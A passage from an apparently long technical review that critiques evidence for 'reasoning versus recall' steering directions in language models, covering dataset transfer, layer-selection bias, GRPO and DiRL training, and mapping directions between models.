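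A direction can also improve performance on the original task simply by biasing the model towards one label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took a direction meant to repair a Llama model's logical reasoning and applied it to related rules that the model could already handle. In all 500 test items, one statement followed from another. The steered model got 202 right (40.4%) and wrongly labelled the other 298 as contradictions, so the direction mainly favoured that label. On a task where "contradiction" was often correct, the same bias could have looked like better reasoning.

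### Why steering on an untouched dataset is better evidence

Hong and colleagues' direction separates reasoning from recall questions across several subjects and languages, and Nabi accepts that one direction can separate such inputs. But testing more datasets adds little evidence that the direction tracks the difference between reasoning and recall if the datasets all share a confound, such as numbers in the reasoning questions. Separation also doesn't show whether the model uses the direction, as Shih and colleagues' test with countries and US states demonstrated. Steering on a new dataset tests whether the direction has the predicted effect on answers that weren't used to fit it.

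A test on a new dataset only works if researchers fix the direction, sign, strength and layer without using results from that dataset. Two signs, four strengths and 15 layers make 120 versions of the same intervention. If each had a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, about six would pass. Researchers can still predict a positive push for some datasets and a negative one for others, if they do so before seeing the results.

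*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that directions can work on new datasets without refitting. It fitted directions for stated confidence only on MATH, a collection of maths problems, then used them to steer three models on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. It steered each model at one layer and reported results for the same strengths, from −0.75 to 0.75, on every dataset. Average stated confidence rose with the strength. Steering that made larger numbers more likely could have the same effect, so the result is stronger evidence that the directions transfer than that they change the model's underlying confidence.

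### A reasoning direction applied to idioms

Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, applied the reasoning direction to a very different task, understanding idioms. They collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about their meanings. They then steered Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B with directions fitted on either MMLU-Pro or their own idiom prompts. The strength was always +0.1 to steer towards reasoning and −0.1 to steer towards recall.

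The questions came in five forms. Two asked what an idiom meant in a sentence or a dialogue. Two more also gave the idiom's meaning in English. The researchers treat these as tests of reasoning, but they mostly require matching the supplied definition to an option. The fifth form gave no context and tested recall.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the MMLU-Pro directions. It averages the detailed results for languages with plentiful, moderate and scarce digital resources, giving each group equal weight:

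| Question | Llama, towards recall | Llama, towards reasoning | Qwen, towards recall | Qwen, towards reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom in a sentence | +0.61 | +0.61 | +1.01 | +1.06 |
| Idiom in a dialogue | +0.30 | +0.38 | +0.90 | +1.01 |
| Sentence, meaning supplied | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| Dialogue, meaning supplied | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| No context | +0.63 | +0.73 | +1.12 | +1.01 |

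Pushing the models towards recall and towards reasoning produced almost the same gains. Averaged across all five forms, Llama gained 0.36 points from the push towards recall and 0.37 from the push towards reasoning, while Qwen gained 0.71 and 0.69. Almheiri and colleagues' summary reports a larger difference for Qwen, 0.78 against 0.41, but their detailed accuracies do not give those figures. On the questions that supplied the meaning, the push towards recall did slightly better in all four comparisons, although a reasoning direction should make the push towards reasoning do better there.

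They suggest that recall and reasoning are hard to separate for idioms, because remembering the possible meanings helps a model choose between them. That is plausible, but the choice of layer is a simpler explanation. They tried 15 layers in Llama and 17 in Qwen, and reported the best layer separately for each language, question form, sign and source of the direction.

Suppose steering at any one layer changes two of 100 answers, each as likely to become right as to become wrong. At a single layer, the average gain is zero and the chance of gaining two points is one in four. With 15 independent layers, the chance that at least one gains two points is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 99%. Real layers are not independent, so the bias from picking the best layer would be smaller, but all the gains in the table are below two points.

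Choosing the layer on separate questions would remove this bias. Some captions mention a validation set, but the paper describes no split, and the reported accuracies are consistent with testing on the full set of questions. For example, the Yoruba data contain 134 dialogues, and Qwen's unsteered accuracy of 24.63% is 33 out of 134. Any validation questions from that set were therefore also test questions.

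The worst layer lowered accuracy by 0.88 points on average. The best layer raised it by about 0.7 points with the MMLU-Pro directions, weighting every language equally. Effects scattered around zero across layers would produce roughly these results.

The largest gain for any language was five points, when Llama's accuracy on Minangkabau idioms without context rose from 29% to 34%. Steering in the opposite direction produced the same gain. The test had 100 questions, and random guessing would score 25%. Even if steering corrected five answers and made no correct answers wrong, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.0625 before correcting for the choice of the best layer. Almheiri and colleagues report no significance tests and no random-direction control.

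They conclude that the MMLU-Pro directions transfer well because these directions do about as well as those from idioms. In their summary, the gains towards recall for Llama are 0.40 points with the MMLU-Pro directions and 0.44 with the idiom directions, and for Qwen they are 0.78 and 0.64. The relative effects, about 0.9 and 1.2, would normally indicate excellent transfer, but the ratio means very little when both effects may be close to zero. Tan and colleagues excluded such cases for this reason.

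Almheiri and colleagues also found that both sources tended to work best at the same layers, which they take as a sign of a shared mechanism. Layer 3, the first they tried, was most often the best. But many settings showed no gain at any layer, and if the software broke ties by keeping the first layer, it would record layer 3 as the best for both sources in those settings even without a shared mechanism. An effect concentrated at layer 3 would also be surprising because Hong and colleagues found the clearest separation in the middle layers.

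Steering also affected scores much less than the test setup did. Qwen-3 4B scored 31.0% on sentences in languages with moderate resources in the main benchmark, but 71.8% on the same category in the steering experiment, even without steering.

### The results closest to the standard

None of these studies of recall and reasoning fully meets the standard on a new task. For their main results, Hong and colleagues used the same collections to fit the direction and to steer the model, and they tuned the strength separately for each collection. The idiom study fixed the direction and strength in advance but not the layer. Huang and colleagues transferred neurons between two tasks, but this worked only one way.

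Zhang's small gains on HellaSwag come closer to meeting the standard, because Zhang found the direction without using HellaSwag data and always steered the model towards generalisation. If Zhang also chose the overall steering strength without that data, the result meets the standard as a test of accuracy. But choosing the right ending of a passage more often doesn't show that the model recalled less or reasoned more, and Zhang reports no random-direction control.

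The best evidence is Hong and colleagues' experiment on GSM-Symbolic, a dataset they did not use to fit the direction. They reported results for a range of strengths, not just the best one, and accuracy changed as predicted for both positive and negative strengths. But GSM-Symbolic consists of altered GSM8K problems, and they did use GSM8K to fit the direction. The experiment therefore shows transfer only to familiar kinds of problems with new details, and even for that it lacks a matched random control.

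## Whether a direction works in other models and after further training

A direction has meaning only in the coordinates of the model it came from. If a model represents the contrast between reasoning and recall questions along (1, 0), rotating its space and matrices by a quarter turn moves the contrast to (0, 1) without changing the outputs. The old vector no longer separates the two groups of questions. Similarly, nothing in training makes two models that start from different random weights use the same axes.

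Researchers can test a direction in another model in three ways. They can refit it by running the same questions through the new model and taking the difference between the new average activations. They can reuse the original vector unchanged, which makes sense only if the two models share an ancestor. Or they can fit a map from the first model's coordinates to the second's and use it to convert the vector.

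Most of the evidence on recall and reasoning comes from refitting. Hong and colleagues computed new directions for each of their eight models. Their success shows that the contrast is easy to find in many models, but a confound in the questions would be just as easy to find. Refitting can even succeed in a network that has learned almost nothing. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* describes refitting directions for harmful prompts at successive points in the training of an OLMo model. The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest points, when the weights were still close to their random starting values. A network at that stage is unlikely to represent the concept of harm, but its activations still depend on the words in the prompt, and harmful and harmless prompts tend to use different words.

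### Before and after GRPO

Nabi looked at what happens to the direction after further training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that another developer had trained with GRPO on GSM8K. Nabi ran the same 400 questions through both models, fitted directions in each, and compared the directions at all 28 layers. "Drift" in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same question.

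| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between old and new mean-difference directions | 0.453 on average, 0.173 at the lowest layer |
| Cosine between old and new probe directions | 0.445 on average, 0.173 at the lowest layer |
| Drift | 0.241 on average, 0.013 at layer 1, 0.511 at layer 28 |
| Best AUROC with refitted directions | 1.00 before, 1.00 after |

The average cosine of 0.453 between the old and new directions corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. The directions aligned closely in the first few layers, least around layer 15, and somewhat more closely after that. Nabi concludes that GRPO preserved information about question type but changed the direction that represents it, and suggests that methods that rely on such a direction should keep re-estimating it.

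The AUROC of 1.00 after training is weak evidence about GRPO's effect, because the words of the questions alone were enough to reach 0.991.

It is also hard to say how large a change a cosine of 0.45 (an angle of 63 degrees) represents. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even the lowest value in the table would be well above chance if activations varied equally in all directions. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can give unrelated directions a larger cosine. Nabi acknowledges that the study doesn't compare these results with directions unrelated to the task. If a direction separating French from English also turned by 63 degrees, the change would not be specific to reasoning.

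The developer trained the checkpoint on GSM8K, which also supplied many of Nabi's reasoning questions. The training data probably included some of those questions, but none of the trivia. Training on only one group could shift that group's average and change the direction.

### Which weights the comparison started from

The cosine similarity between two models' directions is informative only if the models started from the same weights. According to *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, the checkpoint's developer started from Qwen3-0.6B, and the hosting company Featherless lists the same parent model in *Qwen3 0.6B GRPO GSM8K Think* (2025).

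But Qwen also publishes Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has had only pretraining, whereas Qwen3-0.6B has had further training. Nabi describes the starting model as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation", which could mean either. Indirect evidence suggests it was Qwen3-0.6B. The page for *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, a GRPO model from Nabi's earlier project Open Post-Training System, gives Qwen3-0.6B as the "base model", so Nabi may use "base" for whatever model the training began with.

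If Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B-Base after all, the comparison covers all of Qwen's later training as well as the GRPO, and that later training could account for most of the 63 degrees. This is worth checking because the change is large for what seems to be a short run with a modest gain. The checkpoint's label, 180, suggests about 180 training steps, and the developer reports that GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.33% to 60.65%, yet the two models' final-layer activations for the same question had an average cosine of only 0.49. Running both Qwen models and the GRPO checkpoint, all of which are public, through the same code would settle the question.

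### What the old vector could still do

Even if the starting weights match, a low cosine does not show that the old vector has stopped working. Suppose the two groups' averages in the trained model are 10 apart. The whole difference lies along the new mean-difference direction, so the gap along any other unit vector is 10 times its cosine with that direction. For an old vector at a cosine of 0.45, the gap is 4.5. If the scores along the old vector follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, then

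AUROC = Φ(4.5/√2) > 0.99

With a standard deviation of 3, it is Φ(4.5/√18), or about 0.86. A detector can therefore be nearly perfect or mediocre at the same cosine.

Nabi did not score the trained model's activations with the old vector, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. At layer 18 of the starting model, the two groups' average scores were 39.46 apart and the groups barely overlapped. Two normally distributed samples of 200 with averages that far apart would just touch if each had a standard deviation of about 7. If the trained model has the same gap and the same spread along the old vector, the old vector's AUROC would be about 0.96 at the average cosine and 0.75 at the lowest, so it would still be a good detector at many layers but a poor one around the middle of the network.

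Steering with the old vector is riskier. If the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.45, moving an activation 1 unit along the new direction takes a push of 2.2 units along the old one, which also moves the activation about 2 units at right angles to the new direction. Only a steering experiment can show whether this sideways movement does nothing, damages the output, or is the part that changes the behaviour.

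### A training method that keeps the direction fixed

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, published in June 2026, takes the opposite approach to the one Nabi recommends. It describes DiRL, a version of GRPO that computes a reasoning direction once, before training, and uses it to adjust rewards until the end. It works as follows:

1. Compute the mean-difference direction k from final-layer activations at the last token of reasoning and recall questions.
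2. Have the model write 16 answers to each training problem. Average the activations over each answer's tokens and take the dot product with k. Label the answer "reasoning" if the result is above zero and "memorisation" otherwise.
3. Estimate how each answer would change the model if it trained on that answer. Give the answer a novelty score ν between 0 and 1, which is higher when this change is unlike the changes from the other answers labelled as reasoning.
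4. Starting from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, add λν if the label is reasoning and subtract λν if it is memorisation.

The label can outweigh correctness at the paper's default of λ = 1.5. If both answers have the highest novelty, a wrong answer labelled as reasoning gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a correct answer labelled as memorisation gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training would favour the wrong answer. The paper's list of settings instead gives λ as 1.0, in which case both get 0. The researchers picked 1.5 because it did best on AIME25, a set of competition problems that is also one of their four main tests.

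Much therefore depends on whether the labels are right, and there are reasons to doubt them. The boundary is again set arbitrarily at zero, and a direction fitted on the ends of questions may not measure the same thing inside an answer. After training, the method labelled only 40% of the smaller model's answers to AIME25 problems as reasoning. That model solves 7.3% of them, so it seems unlikely that it was reciting most of its attempts. The share labelled as reasoning was higher than under a rival method (35.8%), but DiRL had rewarded answers for falling on that side of the direction, so the difference is not independent evidence of more reasoning.

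The accuracy gains are substantial, however. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 7,500 problems from MATH. The most useful baseline is G²RL, which also rewards novelty but makes no distinction between reasoning and memorisation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a single attempt:

| Model | Test | GRPO | G²RL | DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | MATH500 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 68.5 |
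| 1.7B | AMC | 37.6 | 40.5 | 43.6 |
| 1.7B | GPQA | 22.7 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| 1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 34.6 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| 4B | MATH500 | 77.4 | 79.3 | 83.0 |
| 4B | AMC | 53.0 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| 4B | GPQA | 32.3 | 35.9 | 39.9 |
| 4B | MMLU-Pro | 52.7 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

With the reasoning direction, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 3.9 points higher on MATH500 than with GRPO. G²RL, which uses no reasoning direction, gained 2.4 points over GRPO. For the larger model, the gains were 5.6 points with the direction and 1.9 with G²RL. The differences of 1.5 and 3.7 points are the most plausible estimates of what the direction contributed, though the paper gives no margins of error.

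DiRL also did better on GSM-Symbolic's altered problems. The smaller model scored 77% with DiRL and 67% with G²RL, though the scores were nearly equal, at 47% and 46%, on the most heavily altered version. The researchers don't report plain GRPO's scores on these problems or any scores on the original GSM8K, so the results don't show whether DiRL narrowed the gap between original and altered problems.

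The researchers removed four parts of DiRL one at a time: the extra weight for tokens that lie further along k, the split into two subgroups, the comparison of memorisation answers with reasoning answers, and the opposite signs in the reward. Scores fell each time, and they fell considerably without the split. But the researchers did not replace k with a random direction in any of these tests. Splitting the answers along almost any direction gives training a consistent preference, perhaps for longer answers or a certain layout, and some of these preferences might also raise scores.

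A fair control would use random directions that divide the answers in roughly the same proportions as k. The method doesn't subtract the average activation, so an arbitrary random direction could easily put all 16 answers on the same side of zero. A direction that separates long answers from short ones would be an even better control, since it might improve accuracy without being related to recall.

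DiRL's direction barely changed during training. When the researchers recomputed it at the end, it was 5.75 degrees from the original in the smaller model and 4.86 degrees in the larger (cosines of about 0.995 and 0.996). They also ran a test that Nabi's study lacked, using the original direction to classify questions from the trained model's activations. Its accuracy went from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model and stayed above 0.84 in the larger one.

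These contrast sets are harder than Nabi's because GPT-4o divided the MATH problems between the two groups, so topic alone cannot fully separate the groups. Accuracy on only the MATH problems would show how much the direction detects beyond topic, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

The results of 6 degrees and 63 degrees differ greatly, even though both come from the same family of training methods. DiRL's training may have changed the model less. The DiRL researchers credit a penalty for departing from the original model, but they gave it a weight of only 0.001, so their low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷) may matter as much. DiRL also rewards answers according to the direction, which might hold it in place. Measuring the direction in the models they trained with plain GRPO for comparison would test this. The simplest explanation may be that Nabi's starting weights are uncertain, while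 DiRL's are known.

Nabi did not run DiRL and does not claim that it fails. Nabi points out that a fixed direction could improve training early on even if it no longer matched the model's own contrast by the end. The accuracy gains are therefore not evidence that the direction is stable, nor does its measured stability support the claim that it represents reasoning.

### A vector that steers only the fine-tuned model

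Reusing a vector unchanged works best between closely related models, and even then it can work in only one of them. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model interrupts itself with a word such as "Wait" and reconsiders. They took solutions from DeepSeek-R1, had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtrack, and ran the text through Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. They then computed a mean-difference direction at layer 10 from five tokens shortly before each backtracking sentence.

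Adding this vector to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned for reasoning, made it backtrack much more often. Adding it to the base model did not cause backtracking. A vector computed from the fine-tuned model's own activations had a similar direction (cosine above 0.7) and also steered only the fine-tuned model.

According to a logit lens check, the vector did not work by directly raising the score of words like "Wait". Random noise increased backtracking only slightly, and vectors for other behaviours, such as restating the problem, had much less effect. Ward and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents something that comes before backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the model to act on it. They investigated whether it is uncertainty but found no clear answer.

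Sharing the same coordinates and nearly the same direction was therefore not enough to produce the same effect. For recall and reasoning, this means that steering results from one version of a model may not carry over to another. Hong and colleagues found similar separation in base and instruction-tuned models but steered only the base ones, so the effect of steering the instruction-tuned models is unknown. The backtracking study covers one pair of models and measures word counts rather than accuracy. Backtracking is also a narrower behavior than reasoning, since a model can reason without writing "Wait".

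### One vector in three small reasoning models

In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) reused a vector in two further models, and accuracy improved. They built on SEAL, a method that uses keywords such as "wait" and "verify" to find paragraphs where a model seems to reflect or change its approach. SEAL then subtracts the average activation for ordinary working from the average for those paragraphs. Steering against the resulting vector makes the model reflect less.

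They first tested whether the keywords mark real reflection. At each of 541 such points in the output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they had the model continue the text ten times. At only 36 points did it reflect in at least eight of the ten. They computed a new vector from those 36, removed the part associated with the question's content, and steered all three models with it. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent:

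| Model | No steering | SEAL vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 81.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6 | 75.2 | 81.2 |

These are large gains for a vector that the researchers did not refit. They attribute the transfer to the models' shared architecture and similar training data. But a shared architecture alone would not give the models matching coordinates. The other two models appear to be versions of the DeepSeek model with further training, which is a more likely explanation. If so, this is evidence that a useful vector can still work after substantial further training, which supports DiRL's account over Nabi's.

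The gains may be weak evidence of better reasoning, though. Steering cut the source model's average output from 1,547 words to 1,008, so more answers may have finished within the 4,096-token limit. The limit affects accuracy, since the source model without steering solved only 18.2% of the problems when limited to 1,024 tokens. Counting the unfinished answers, or raising the limit until nearly all of them finish, would show how much of the improvement remains. An instruction to reflect less raised the source model's accuracy to 67.2%, but Zhuang and colleagues report no such comparison for the other two models, and no comparison with a random direction of equal size.

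### Mapping a direction into another model

For models with no common ancestor, researchers have to estimate how the coordinates correspond. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this by running neutral text through models A and B and fitting an affine map, which consists of a matrix M and a constant vector b:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

If a map takes each activation x in model A to Mx + b in model B, it takes a steering direction v to Mv, because v is the difference between two activations and b cancels. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps vectors from small models to larger ones of the same family, but uses Mv + b, which adds the same b to every mapped vector. The mapped versions of v and −v would then no longer be opposites, which would distort a test that steers in both directions.

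Converting a probe from one model to another requires a different rule from converting a steering vector. Suppose model B's activations are the same as model A's except that the first number is doubled. Steering by (1, 1) in A corresponds to steering by (2, 1) in B. But a probe with weights (1, 1) in A needs weights (0.5, 1) in B to give the same score, because halving the first weight cancels the doubling. The same vector in A therefore corresponds to two different vectors in B, with a cosine of 0.8. In general, the probe's weights for B are its weights for A multiplied by the transpose of the matrix that maps B's activations back to A's. A reasoning direction could fail to transfer simply because a researcher used the steering rule for a probe, or the reverse.

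*VERS* (2026) maps a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B into larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters. At every size, the mapped direction shortened the output and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each model, and all the models belong to one family.

The study also used its maps to convert activations from two larger models into the small model's space, describe them in words there, and rebuild them from the descriptions. The rebuilt activations kept only 33–39% of the original variance, compared with 63% within the small model. A map can therefore carry one steering direction while losing much of the other information in the activations.

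There is also some evidence that directions transfer across model families, but it comes from emotion vectors. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) moved these vectors between Ministral-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, models that process both images and text. For pairs involving Ministral-3, a map fitted on either neutral faces or 3,000 generic images restored the vectors' ability to steer. Mapping did not help between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Although these models come from different developers, their vectors already corresponded, probably because InternVL3.5 is built on Qwen language models.

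None of these studies maps a direction for recall and reasoning from one model to another, and there appears to be no published test of such a direction in a large reasoning model from 2026. Mapping would not remove a confound, because a direction that tracks maths in one model should map to a direction that tracks maths in another. It would still be a harder test than refitting the direction in the second model, because the map is learned from neutral text and doesn't use the second model's activations on the contrast set.

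LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B would be convenient for testing whether a reasoning direction transfers between models. Hong and colleagues steered both, and both have 4,096 numbers per activation, so researchers could add LLaMA's reasoning direction to Mistral either unchanged or after mapping it into Mistral's activation space. The unmapped direction should do little beyond disturbing the model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which carries word vectors between models by a fitted rotation, suggests further controls: a random direction, Mistral's own direction, and a rotation fitted after shuffling which concepts are paired. If the mapped direction changed Mistral's answers to altered maths problems almost as much as Mistral's own direction does, and the shuffled map had no such effect, the two models would share corresponding reasoning directions as well as a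 method for finding them.
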